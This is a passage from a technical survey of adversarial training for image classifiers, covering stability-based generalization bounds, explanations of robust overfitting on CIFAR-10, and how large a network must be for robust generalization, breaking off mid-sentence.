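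Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, removed this defect by limiting the size of the kinks. Suppose the gradient of the clean loss changes by at most $L_x$ per unit of input. The attacker's choices for two sets of weights are both within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and the gradient can jump by at most $2L_x\epsilon$. A step on the same example then increases the distance by at most $2\alpha L_x\epsilon$, and the expected gap is at most

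$$2\alpha L L_x\,\epsilon\, T + \frac{2\alpha L^2 T}{n}.$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the bound for ordinary training. The first term grows with the radius and the training time and does not contain $n$. For the CIFAR-10 run above, with $L_x = 1$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the first term is about 49, or 1,600 times the second, so the bound is vacuous even with favorable constants. Their bound for non-convex losses has a similar term.

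### Do the lower bounds match?

Xing and colleagues constructed a smooth clean loss and an attack for which the distance between the runs is at least of order $\alpha\sqrt T + \alpha T/n$ once $T \ge n$. This lower bound matches their upper bound up to constants. The lower bound of Xiao and colleagues is of order $\alpha L_x\epsilon\sqrt T + \alpha L T/n$. Its first term is smaller than the one in their upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt T$, which is about 280 in the CIFAR-10 run.

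In their example, two training samples differ in one data point. On the first sample, the loss is flat at the starting point, so the weights never move. On the second, the different data point nudges the weights off the flat region, and each later step moves a different weight by a fixed amount. These moves are at right angles, so $T$ of them add up to a distance proportional to $\sqrt T$. Their function has kinks of the right size, but they do not derive it from an attack on a smooth loss.

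Both results are about the distance between weights, but two classifiers whose weights are far apart can generalize equally well. If the network and the number of steps are fixed, the gap must vanish as $n$ grows, because after $T$ steps the weights are within $\alpha L T$ of where they started, and a finite cover of that region is enough for uniform convergence. The first term of the 2022 bound therefore can't describe the gap as $n$ goes to infinity. It could still matter when there are far more weights than training images, as there are in practice.

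### Bounds that depend on the data

Uniform stability is defined by the worst pair of samples. On-average stability instead averages over samples from the distribution, and it also bounds the expected gap. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) used it to derive a bound that depends on how noisy the gradients are and how far the starting weights are from the best ones. For convex losses, this improves only the part of the bound that shrinks with $n$, and the term $2\alpha L L_x\epsilon T$ remains.

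The non-convex bound replaces the smoothness constant $\beta$ with a number $\gamma \le \beta$ that depends on the curvature of the loss at the starting weights. With step sizes $c/t$ and one pass through the data, the bound shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/(1+c\gamma)}$ when there is no attack. When $\epsilon$ is positive, an extra factor of $n^{1/(1+c\gamma)}$ cancels this rate, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

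The bound changes with the data. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding small perturbations, designed to ruin adversarial training, to both the training and test images of CIFAR-10. The effective poisons narrowed the robust generalization gap, and on CIFAR-100 stronger poison narrowed the gap and lowered robust test accuracy.

### The sign step in PGD

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, object that the limit of $2L_x\epsilon$ on the kinks holds for any rule that moves an image within its perturbation set, including a weak attack. The 2022 bound therefore can't explain why the choice of training attack affects the gap. They measure instead how far the attacked image moves when the weights change. For an attack $\pi$, the expansiveness is

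$$q_c(\pi) = \sup_{x,y}\;\sup_{\|\theta-\theta'\|>c} \frac{\|\pi(x; y,\theta) - \pi(x; y,\theta')\|}{\|\theta - \theta'\|}.$$

The cutoff $c$ leaves out tiny weight changes, for which the ratio can be arbitrarily large. In the one-dimensional example, the attacked input jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 as $\theta$ goes from 0.99 to 1.01, a ratio of 50.

PGD jumps in the same way because it uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Suppose a coordinate is 0.001 for one set of weights and $-0.001$ for a slightly different set. With a step of 2 on the 0–255 scale, PGD moves the pixel up by 2 for the first set and down by 2 for the second, a difference of 4. If we replace the sign with the smooth function $\tanh(10g)$, where $g$ is the gradient coordinate, the pixel moves up or down by only 0.02, a difference of 0.04.

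Tian and Mao proved that the expected distance between two runs is at most

$$\frac{2L}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2 + \frac{q_c(\pi)\,L_x}{\beta}\Big)^t.$$

For a fixed number of steps, the whole expression shrinks like $1/n$. But the terms of the sum at least double with every step, so after 100 steps the sum exceeds $10^{30}$ even for an attack with zero expansiveness, and no data set is large enough to offset that. For convex losses the 2 becomes a 1, and the bound reduces to the ordinary one when expansiveness is zero.

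If the test attack is also PGD with the sign step, Tian and Mao's bound on the gap approaches a constant instead of zero. The constant is proportional to $1 - \delta/B$, where $\delta$ is the expected distance between the two runs and $B$ is the largest possible distance, so it is largest when the runs agree. This looks more like an artefact of the proof than the sign of intrinsic difficulty that Tian and Mao take it to be, because an algorithm whose two runs always agree has no gap.

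The experiments are more informative. They used a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with ten-step attacks that replaced the sign of the gradient $g$ with $\tanh(\gamma g)$, where $\gamma$ here sets the steepness. The gap narrowed as $\gamma$ fell from $10^5$ to 1, on clean images and under both the tanh and sign attacks. Training with $\gamma = 10^5$, which is almost the sign function, produced robust overfitting, but training with $\gamma = 10$ did not. Using the raw gradient also kept the gap small throughout.

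These networks were not robust, however. Those trained with a small $\gamma$ or the raw gradient often failed against ordinary PGD even on their training images. A smooth step barely moves a pixel when the gradient is small, so training with it is close to ordinary training, which left VGG-19 with a robust gap of zero. The experiment therefore changes the attack's smoothness and strength together.

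A second experiment partly separates the two. The sign step is the steepest direction when the step is limited in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and other $\ell_p$ norms give other steps. Tian and Mao tried values of $p$ from 1 to 8 and adjusted the step sizes so that the balls of allowed steps had equal volume. The gap tended to grow with $p$ and exceeded 30 points for nearly every $p$ of 1.3 or more. The sign step was still the strongest attack, so attack strength may explain much of this result too.

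### Algorithms designed for stability

Xing and colleagues proposed adding random noise to both the weights and the inputs at every step. The gradient, averaged over the noise, changes gradually across a kink in the loss. They proved that the noise helps for linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, and found that it narrowed the gap for deep networks on CIFAR-10. Without noise, their bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if training takes $n^2$ steps of size $n^{-3/2}$, a schedule they call impractical. For CIFAR-10, that means 2.5 billion steps of size about $10^{-7}$.

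Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, remove the $\epsilon$ term by keeping two sets of weights, $\theta$ and an anchor $u$. Their algorithm, ME-A, alternates between two updates:

1. Train $\theta$ on the robust loss plus a penalty $\frac p2\|\theta - u\|^2$ for moving away from the anchor.
2. Move $u$ part of the way towards $\theta$.

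For a convex loss, the penalty makes the first problem so strongly curved that replacing one example moves its exact solution by at most $2L/(pn)$, even if the loss has kinks. The minimum of the penalized loss as a function of $u$, called the Moreau envelope, is smooth, so moving the anchor cannot push two runs apart. Each anchor update of size $\alpha$ therefore adds at most $2\alpha L/n$ to the distance, as in ordinary training, and the gap after $T$ updates is at most $2\alpha L^2T/n$.

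The proof extends to weakly convex losses, which become convex after adding a large enough quadratic. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (2021) shows that the maximum of finitely many weakly convex functions is also weakly convex, so the loss stays weakly convex under an attack that chooses among finitely many options. The gap of ME-A is then at most of order $T^q/n$ for some $q < 1$.

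The guarantee requires solving the first problem almost exactly, which takes on the order of $n^2$ gradient steps in total. For CIFAR-10 that is 2.5 billion steps, while a 200-epoch run processes 10 million images, so the theorem does not cover the experiments, which use far less training. When $p$ is close to zero, ME-A becomes stochastic weight averaging, a common technique that evaluates a running average of the weights, and the two perform about equally well.

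A toy experiment fits the theory less well than it appears to. Xiao and colleagues estimated the centre of a 10-dimensional Gaussian from up to 100,000 examples, using the $\ell_1$ distance as the loss, and report that the gap of plain SGD did not converge to zero. But for this loss, the difference between population and sample risk shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for all estimates at once, and at 100,000 examples it averages less than 0.05. They may have plotted excess risk, which stays above zero because plain SGD with a fixed step size keeps jittering around the minimum.

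On CIFAR-10, ME-A largely prevented the late drop in robust test accuracy. The table shows robust test errors under AutoAttack for a WRN-28-10, calculated from the reported accuracies. The extra data are images with guessed labels.

| Training loss | Extra data | SGD (%) | ME-A (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | no | 49.20 | 48.34 | 0.86 |
| Plain adversarial | yes | 41.59 | 40.86 | 0.73 |
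| TRADES | no | 48.09 | 44.77 | 3.32 |
| TRADES | yes | 40.55 | 37.24 | 3.31 |

The extra data lowered the error by about 7.5 points in every case, and ME-A lowered it by 1 to 3 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the two improvements add up because they shrink separate terms of the bound. But if the $\epsilon$ term were 1,600 times the other one, extra data would hardly help plain SGD, and removing the $\epsilon$ term would help a great deal.

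### Testing the predictions

The 2022 bound predicts that the gap grows with the radius and with the sum of all the step sizes. A convex problem is the fairest test because the bound's assumptions can hold there. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extended the bound to ten agents that train separately and average their weights with their neighbours', then tested it on logistic regression in 200 dimensions with ten examples per agent. The gap grew with both the radius and the number of steps. It was also smaller when every agent shared weights with every other than when they worked alone. The bound does not predict this difference because it does not depend on which agents communicate.

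The stability bound grows with the sum of the step sizes, but for deep networks this predicts the wrong timing. In the CIFAR-10 schedule of Rice and colleagues, which Xiao and colleagues also used, the epochs before the first learning rate cut contribute 95% of that sum. The bound should therefore grow almost entirely before the cut, but robust test error rises only after it. A constant $L_x$ can't explain this pattern, although the loss might have sharper kinks in the region the network enters after the cut.

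In theory, weight averaging also halves the bound, because the average distance between two runs during training is about half their final distance. Weight averaging does help in practice, but the halved bound still grows steadily with $T$.

The gap does grow with more epochs, as the bounds suggest. Wang and colleagues saw it grow throughout training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues trained with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 to match their theory, and robust test accuracy fell late in training. The fall was nearly proportional to the number of training steps $T$ at a radius of 2/255 and closer to proportional to $\sqrt T$ at large radii. The 2021 and 2022 bounds together may explain this. Both hold for convex losses, so the smaller one applies. The $\sqrt T$ bound becomes the smaller one after about $(L/(2L_x\epsilon))^2$ steps, which comes sooner when the radius is large.

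The bound also implies an ideal time to stop, when further training would widen the gap more than it reduces training error. With $L = L_x = 1$ and a radius of 8/255, that point comes about 40 times earlier than without an attack. This agrees with the finding that early stopping matters much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

**Radius.** Wang and colleagues measured the gap at radii from 0 to 8/255. It increased with the radius and was already large at 2/255. In the fixed-rate runs of Xiao and colleagues, robust test accuracy also fell faster at larger radii, up to 10/255. But in the ResNet-18 experiments described earlier, the late rise in test error was smaller at radii above 8/255. At large radii a network may no longer fit its attacked training images, which limits overfitting, an effect the bound does not capture.

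The evidence conflicts on whether a weaker training attack widens the gap. Xiao and colleagues derive larger bounds for inexact attacks. Xing and colleagues do too, and they also found larger gaps in simulations with simple models. Tian and Mao found smaller gaps when they weakened the attack on deep networks, though much of the narrowing came from higher error on the training images.

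## Why does robust test error rise late in training?

In the CIFAR-10 runs of Rice and colleagues, robust test error rose only after the first learning rate cut, a pattern the stability bounds do not predict. An explanation has to identify what changes at that point. Researchers have attributed the rise to the labels, particular training examples, the perturbed images generated during training, and the shape of the loss surface. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2024, but the rise still appears in experiments from 2025 and 2026.

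### Memorized labels

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that a one-hot training label, which puts 100% probability on one class, can be wrong for an attacked image even when it is right for the original. Some photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attacker can push them most of the way across. A good classifier would be unsure about the resulting images, but the training loss still rewards certainty. On this account, the network does not fit these images at first but memorizes them once the learning rate has fallen, which makes it less robust on new images.

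Networks have enough capacity to memorize attacked training images. Dong and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, and a WRN-28-10 trained on them with TRADES fit nearly all of the attacked images. Plain PGD training failed to fit random labels in every setting they tried, which they attributed to its gradient changing abruptly as the weights change (the kinks described in the previous section). It succeeded when they started with the loss on clean images and gradually switched to the loss on attacked ones. When only some labels were random, the robust generalization gap widened steadily as the share of random labels grew.

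Dong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that real labels cause the same problem. First, robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation radius was small, where a one-hot label is more likely to be appropriate. Second, the same images tended to be hard for two networks trained from different random seeds. When the researchers ranked all the training images by robust loss for each network, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order.

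Both observations fit other explanations too. Images can be hard without having a bad label, and a small radius makes the whole problem easier. The hypothesis suggests that the late rise should grow with the radius, since larger perturbations make the labels less appropriate. But in the 2025 ResNet-18 experiments described earlier, the rise shrank at radii above 8/255, perhaps because the networks could not fit the hard images and so had less to memorize.

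The remedy Dong and colleagues propose is temporal ensembling. It keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions for each training image, with 90% weight on the old average and 10% on the newest prediction, and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \Big\{ \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i) + w\,\|f_\theta(x') - \hat p_i\|_2^2 \Big\}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is $p_i$ rescaled to sum to 1, and $w$ rises gradually to 30. If the network has been giving "cat" a probability of 50% for an image, the penalty discourages a sudden move to 100%. Dong and colleagues compared this method with others on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust test errors, calculated from the reported accuracies.

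| Method | Best error, 10-step PGD (%) | Final error, 10-step PGD (%) | Rise (points) | Final error, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.36 | 55.08 | 7.72 | 58.16 |
| With label smoothing | 46.30 | 51.10 | 4.80 | 55.61 |
| With co-teaching | 48.73 | 49.48 | 0.75 | 51.51 |
| With self-adaptive training | 46.19 | 46.69 | 0.50 | 50.27 |
| With temporal ensembling | 44.21 | 45.17 | 0.96 | 50.38 |

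Label smoothing, the most direct fix for one-hot labels, moves a little probability from the given class to all the others. It removed less than half of the rise in robust test error, but it softens every label equally, whereas the hypothesis concerns only the hard images. Temporal ensembling and self-adaptive training use the network's own predictions to adjust the target for each image, and both removed nearly all of the rise. This doesn't prove that the labels were at fault, because a penalty on sudden changes in predictions would also slow the fitting of images with good labels.

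The 2026 distillation experiments described earlier are better evidence because they varied the teacher that supplied the targets, and a teacher that was less certain about hard images almost removed the late rise in robust test error.

### Small-loss and low-quality examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and discarded attacked images whose current loss fell in a chosen range. The late rise disappeared when they discarded images with small losses, but remained when they discarded images with large losses around epoch 100, before overfitting sets in. Dong and colleagues blame hard images, which have large losses, and Yu and colleagues explicitly disagree.

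One explanation is that some attacked images become too easy as the network grows more robust, and that fitting them further raises robust test error. In the experiments behind this explanation, most of the effect came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate cut.

The remedy of Yu and colleagues counts any loss below 1.5 as small on CIFAR-10. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right label, so a loss below 1.5 means a probability above about 22%. A misclassified image can therefore count as small-loss, for example if the network assigns 30% to the right label and 60% to a wrong one.

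The ablation is also weaker evidence about which images do harm than it seems. An image drops out of training while its loss is below the threshold and returns if its loss rises again, so the network can't fit any image closely, hard or easy, and has little opportunity to overfit. The experiment shows that the late rise requires close fitting, but the label account assumes this too.

The first version of their remedy scales up every small loss to 1.5, which is equivalent to training on those images with a larger learning rate. Under 20-step PGD, its robust test error was 43.1% at both the best and last checkpoints, while the error of plain adversarial training rose from 47.7% to 55.6%. Under AutoAttack, however, the same network had a final error of 73.1%, compared with 57.9% for plain training. Yu and colleagues expected some weakness of this kind and say that it does not matter for identifying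 the cause, but it does weaken their case, because a PGD curve can't show that overfitting has gone if PGD misses so many of the network's errors. A second version, which perturbs the weights to raise the small losses, did better under AutoAttack, with a final error of 49.7%.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked training images by the share of epochs in which the network classified the attacked image correctly, and called the images with low shares low-quality. The ranking was similar across random seeds, training methods and architectures. Many of the lowest-ranked images look ambiguous to a person, especially after the attack, but Dong, Liu and Shang inspected them and concluded that they are not simply mislabelled.

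They then split the CIFAR-10 training set into two class-balanced halves by this ranking. Training on the better half gave high robustness and almost no robust overfitting, unlike training on the other half. Removing the worst images from the full set also eliminated the late rise in robust test error, once about 30% were gone with plain PGD training or about 50% with TRADES. Removing the same number of images at random did not eliminate the rise, so the smaller training set does not explain the result.

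Dong, Liu and Shang also found that they could discard the lowest-quality 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet and lose less than one point of robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint. In ordinary training, by contrast, the low-quality half of the data gave higher clean accuracy than the high-quality half. They conjecture that a network forgets robust features when it learns ambiguous images under attack, but the removal experiments do not test this.

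The two studies partly agree, because an image's loss changes during training but its quality ranking, computed over the whole training history, is fixed. An ambiguous photograph of a frog might have a loss of 2.5 at epoch 99 and 0.4 at epoch 120. Dong, Liu and Shang would call it low-quality throughout. Yu and colleagues would count it as a small-loss image once the network fits it, and they attribute the rise in robust test error to images whose loss fell this way.

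Studies disagree about whether robust test error still rises if images are discarded when their loss is large, as the frog's is at epoch 100. Yu and colleagues found that it does. Dong, Liu and Shang found that it does not, but they removed their images before training began. Co-teaching, in the table above, supports the second result, with a rise of only 0.75 points. It trains two networks together, and each picks small-loss images for the other to learn from, which filters out the hard ones.

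The timing of the removal might explain the difference, if 100 epochs of training on the hard images had already done lasting damage. The thresholds might also matter, because some harmful images could have had middling losses at epoch 100, too small for removal.

### Perturbed images that become harder to learn from

In adversarial training, the perturbed images change as the network trains, because the attack always targets the current weights. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, asked whether these images become harder to learn from. They saved the network at many points during adversarial training and used each saved network to attack all the training and test images. They then trained a new network on each fixed set of perturbed training images, with no further attacks, and measured its error on the matching perturbed test images.

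On CIFAR-10, the fresh networks' error rose from 3.6% at the 80th checkpoint to 23.9% at the 120th, as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 49%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet it rose from 21.7% at the 20th checkpoint to 38.5% at the 60th, again alongside robust overfitting, which started earlier there. On MNIST, where robust overfitting does not occur, it stayed low throughout. More weight decay reduced both this error and the robust gap.

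This is surprising, since a fresh network shares only the images with the adversarially trained one. It means that part of the difficulty late in training is in the data, so a different network trained on the same images would face it too.

The early error of 3.6% is about the same as that of ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10, so at that stage the attack made the images no harder to classify. One possible reason is that the attack uses the true label, and a perturbation that always pushes cats in one direction and dogs in another reveals that label. If so, some of the later rise comes from the perturbations becoming less predictable and so less informative. This can't explain the whole rise, because the late images were much harder than clean ones.

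Tian and Mao measured this predictability by starting the attack from two random points near the same image and computing the squared distance between the two results, which they call local dispersion. It grew during training. The attacked images also moved closer to the originals, but the directions of the perturbations spread out more. For a linear classifier, every attack points the same way, so Tian and Mao suspect that the spread reflects an increasingly crooked decision boundary. Local dispersion is measured with fixed weights, unlike the expansiveness in their 2025 paper, which compares two sets of weights.

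They also prove a bound on the generalization gap that grows with dispersion, but the theorem adds little to the measurements. As stated, it covers a single function chosen before sampling, and for such a function a standard inequality gives a smaller bound that doesn't depend on dispersion. The bound can't hold simultaneously for every function that meets its conditions. For example, a function that is zero at every training image and rises with the distance from the nearest one satisfies the smoothness condition but generalizes very badly.

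The experiment shows a correlation but does not establish which way the causation runs. The network might overfit because its data became harder, or it might have made the data harder when it changed its decision boundary to fit a few difficult images.

### Curvature and flat minima

The curvature of the training loss at a minimum measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away. Moving a distance $s$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\lambda s^2/2$. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. A minimum is flat if all the eigenvalues are small and sharp if some are large.

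Sharp minima are risky because the loss on new data has its minimum in a slightly different place. If the two minima are 0.1 apart in one direction, the extra loss on new data is 0.005 when the curvature in that direction is $\lambda = 1$, and 0.5 when $\lambda = 100$.

Tian and Mao cite two earlier studies, by Wu and colleagues (2020) and by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), that link robust overfitting to sharp minima. In their memorization study, Dong and colleagues tested four measures that might predict the robust generalization gap, and flatness in weight space was more reliable than the other three. Two norms of the weights and the curvature of the loss with respect to the input failed to predict the gap, and networks trained on random labels could score as less complex than networks trained on true labels.

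Flatness alone has a known weakness. In a plain ReLU network we can double all the weights in one layer and halve those in the next without changing any output. The total curvature in the doubled layer then falls by a factor of four, although the classifier is the same. The weight-curvature index, which Xu and Zhang, in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, introduced in 2024, avoids this by multiplying the two quantities:

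$$\mathrm{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2 \cdot \mathrm{Tr}(H_k)},$$

where $W_k$ holds the weights of layer $k$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$ is the sum of the curvatures in that layer. Doubling the weights multiplies the first factor by four and divides the second by four.

Xu and Zhang tracked the index over 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The index followed the robust generalization gap closely, though with large fluctuations that they could not explain. Weight norms mattered most early in training, and curvature after the learning rate cut at epoch 100.

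They also adjusted the learning rate whenever the index passed a threshold. The rise in robust test error on CIFAR-10 shrank from 6.7 points to 0.8, and the final error fell from 53.7% to 47.0%. This worked about equally well for every threshold from 10 to 100, so the index seems to matter less than the adjustment. The theory they cite suggests that the rule should lower the learning rate when curvature is high. If the rule mostly does this, the weights barely move afterward, which has much the same effect as early stopping.

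The current version of this work is a different paper. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, treat the weights as a random cloud, since SGD picks its batches at random, and follow the cloud's mean and covariance through training. They put this into a PAC-Bayes bound of the kind described earlier. Two of its terms carry the explanation:

$$\frac12\sum_i \lambda_i\sigma_i^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_i \ln \sigma_i^2 .$$

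Here $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the weights in that direction, and $\beta$ is a constant that the theorist chooses, usually of order $\sqrt n$. The first term is the extra loss from random variation in the weights where the loss is curved. The second penalizes a very narrow weight distribution.

The learning rate matters because it limits how sharp a minimum SGD can stay in. With learning rate $\eta$ and momentum $\kappa$ (the fraction of the previous step carried into the next), the weights are stable only if every curvature $\lambda_i$ of the loss is below $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$. With the usual momentum of 0.9, this limit is 38 at $\eta = 0.1$ and rises to 380 after the cut to $\eta = 0.01$.

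Xu and Zhang explain the curve in two stages. Right after the cut, the steps are smaller, so the cloud contracts and the first term drops, which suddenly improves robust test error. With the limit lifted, training moves into sharper regions to reduce the training loss further. They estimated that between epochs 100 and 150 the curvatures grew about fourfold and the gradient noise roughly doubled. Eventually the first term rises again, and robust test error rises with it.

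The limit also explains the SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues, in which robust test error began to rise before any cut in the learning rate. At their starting learning rate of 0.01, the limit is already 380.

The role of curvature in the second stage is less clear. Consider plain SGD in one direction, with gradient noise of variance $c$. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2 c$, so the variance settles at $\eta c/(\lambda(2-\eta\lambda))$. The first term is then

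$$\frac12\lambda\sigma^2 = \frac{\eta c}{2(2 - \eta\lambda)}.$$

Higher curvature has little effect on the term because a sharper valley also holds the weights more tightly, and the two effects mostly cancel. After the cut, a fourfold increase in curvature raises the term by only about 50%, even in a direction that started at the old limit, while doubling the noise doubles the term in every direction. Curvature could matter more if the variance adjusted to it slowly, but in sharp directions the variance settles within a few steps, and the rise takes tens of epochs. In this simplified model, growth in gradient noise explains more of the second stage than growth in curvature does.

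The size of the bound's terms raises another problem. Xu and Zhang say that the narrowing penalty cannot offset the drop in the first term. With $\beta = \sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 224$, a tenfold contraction adds about 0.005 to the penalty in each direction. About 200 such directions would cancel a drop of 1 in the loss, and a ResNet-18 has around 11 million weights. The two-stage account may be right, but the measured curvature and noise support it more than the bound does.

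### Which accounts fit together

The curvature and example-based accounts are compatible because they answer different questions. A large learning rate would keep the network out of the sharp regions where it could fit ambiguous images, and cutting the rate would let it enter them. This would also explain the perturbation results, because as the boundary bends around these images, attacks on nearby points spread out and the perturbed data become harder for any network to learn from. No single study has tested this whole explanation.

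The real conflict is over which images do the harm, and Tian and Mao point out that other researchers had already noticed it by 2022. A clean test would start from one saved network at the moment of the cut, with a fixed list of the 30% of training images that it had classified correctly least often. Training would then continue in four ways:

1. on all the images as usual;
2. without the listed images;
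3. with the listed images, but with the network's averaged predictions as their labels;
4. without an equal number of the easiest images.

If one-hot labels on hard images are the cause, the second and third runs should show no late rise in robust test error, and the fourth should look like the first. If images that have become too easy are the cause, only the fourth should improve. If the second run still shows the rise but a network never trained on the listed images does not, the damage happened before the cut.

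Tracking curvature in all four runs would test the remaining explanation, from Xu and Zhang. If it is right, curvature and gradient noise should grow in the runs where robust test error rises late and not in the others. If both grow just as much in a run with no rise, their growth is a side effect of small steps. Robust error should be measured with AutoAttack in every run, since the loss-scaling result shows how misleading PGD can be here.

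## Does robust generalization need larger networks than robust fitting?

The explanations of the late rise assume a fixed network, but a network may also be too small to be robust on new images even if it is large enough to resist every attack on its training images. Wider networks reached lower robust test error in experiments by Rice and colleagues, and theorists have tried to work out how large a network must be for robust fitting and for robust generalization.

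### The size needed to fit attacked training images

To fit $n$ training examples robustly, a network only has to give the right label inside $n$ perturbation sets. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network with about $nd$ weights, up to logarithms, can do this. They assume that examples with different labels are at least $2s$ apart and that the attack radius $\epsilon$ is below $s/2$. Such a network can compute the distance from the input to each training example, using about $d$ weights per example, and output an example's label if its distance is at most $\epsilon$.

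For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 154 million, which is more than networks need in practice. The corresponding lower bound is only of order $\sqrt{nd}$, about 12,400. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) adversarially trained a 34-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at four widths. Its accuracy on attacked training images was 64.2% at width factor 1, 79.8% at 2, 97.4% at 5 and 99.6% at 10. At width factor 10, the network has about 46 million weights.

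Robust fitting takes a larger network than ordinary fitting. After adversarial training on MNIST, Li and Li's smaller convolutional networks gave every attacked image the same label, with 11.7% training accuracy, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers at the same sizes.

### Classes that are easy to separate but hard to separate robustly

If two classes are at least $2s$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearer class is robust to attacks of radius below $s$, because moving an input by less than $s$ cannot bring it closer to the wrong class. The question is whether a network of reasonable size can represent this classifier.

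Li and colleagues showed that some separated classes require a network of exponential size even without an attacker. Photographs can't be like that, since ordinary networks classify them well. Li and colleagues therefore added the condition that a hyperplane separates the classes, which makes standard learning easy, and proved that robust learning can still require exponential size.

In two dimensions with $s = 0.1$, the construction places five points at horizontal positions 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each point has height 0.501 if its label is $+$ and 0.499 if it is $-$. A horizontal line at height 0.5 classifies them all correctly, but an attacker with radius 0.05 can push any point across it. A robust boundary has to pass at least 0.05 below every $+$ point and at least 0.05 above every $-$ point, so it must move up and down as the labels change. In ten dimensions, the points form a grid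 over nine of them, with $5^9$ (about 2 million) positions.

In general the grid has $K^{d-1}$ positions, where $K$ is $1/(2s)$ rounded down, and the labels can follow any pattern. The attacker can move every point onto the plane, so a robust classifier must reproduce the pattern on the plane itself. If networks with $M$ weights could do this for every pattern, they could label $K^{d-1}$ points in every possible way, and their VC dimension would be at least $K^{d-1}$. All networks with up to $M$ weights fit inside one network with about $M^3$ weights, and the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most about the square of its number of weights. So $M^6$ must be at least about $K^{d-1}$, which gives

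$$M \gtrsim K^{(d-1)/6}.$$

A counting argument extends this to networks that may fail on a tenth of the points.

At $s = 8/255$ and $d = 3072$, $K$ is 15 and the bound is about $10^{600}$ weights. No network could be that large, and no data set could cover the grid, which has about $10^{3600}$ positions. If the pattern is random, the tiny height difference is the only sign of a new point's label, and the attacker can erase it. A learner of any size would then have to guess at every position missing from its training set. The example therefore makes robust learning hard as much because data is limited as because network size is. It is also a worst case, since a simple pattern needs only a small network.

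Li and colleagues conjecture that the drop in robust test accuracy on real data comes from the networks' limited expressive power rather than the training algorithms. The theorem does not settle this, because it does not show that photographs resemble the hard patterns.

### Data with few intrinsic dimensions

Images may occupy a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. If that manifold has $k$ dimensions, Li and colleagues proved that a size of order

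$$\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{s-\epsilon}\right)^{\tilde k}, \qquad \tilde k = O(k\log d),$$

is enough up to logarithms, while some classes on the manifold need at least of order $(2s\sqrt{d/k})^{-k/2}$. Both are exponential in $k$, where the earlier bounds were exponential in $d$.

Suppose that CIFAR-10 has 40 intrinsic dimensions, which is one published estimate for ImageNet. If the classes are just over twice the attack radius of 8/255 apart, the lower bound is about 160,000 weights, ignoring constants, far fewer than in the networks people already train. If that distance doubles, the lower bound falls below one weight, but the upper bound is still more than $10^{130}$. These theorems therefore barely narrow down the required network size.

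The upper bound also assumes that the attacker stays on the manifold. PGD does not, since it can add pixel noise that no natural photograph contains.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit change in its input. Suppose the inputs have length about 1 and the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$ with noise variance $\sigma^2 > 0$. If a function with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error at least $\tau$ below $\sigma^2$, then with high probability

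$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithms. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ labels, but then the Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping it constant takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof rests on a property called isoperimetry, which high-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have. It means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is close to its average on almost all inputs. Such a function can't be near $+1$ on a large share of inputs and near $-1$ on another large share, so one of the two has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. If the labels are random signs, a fixed function therefore fits all $n$ of them with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. For $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most

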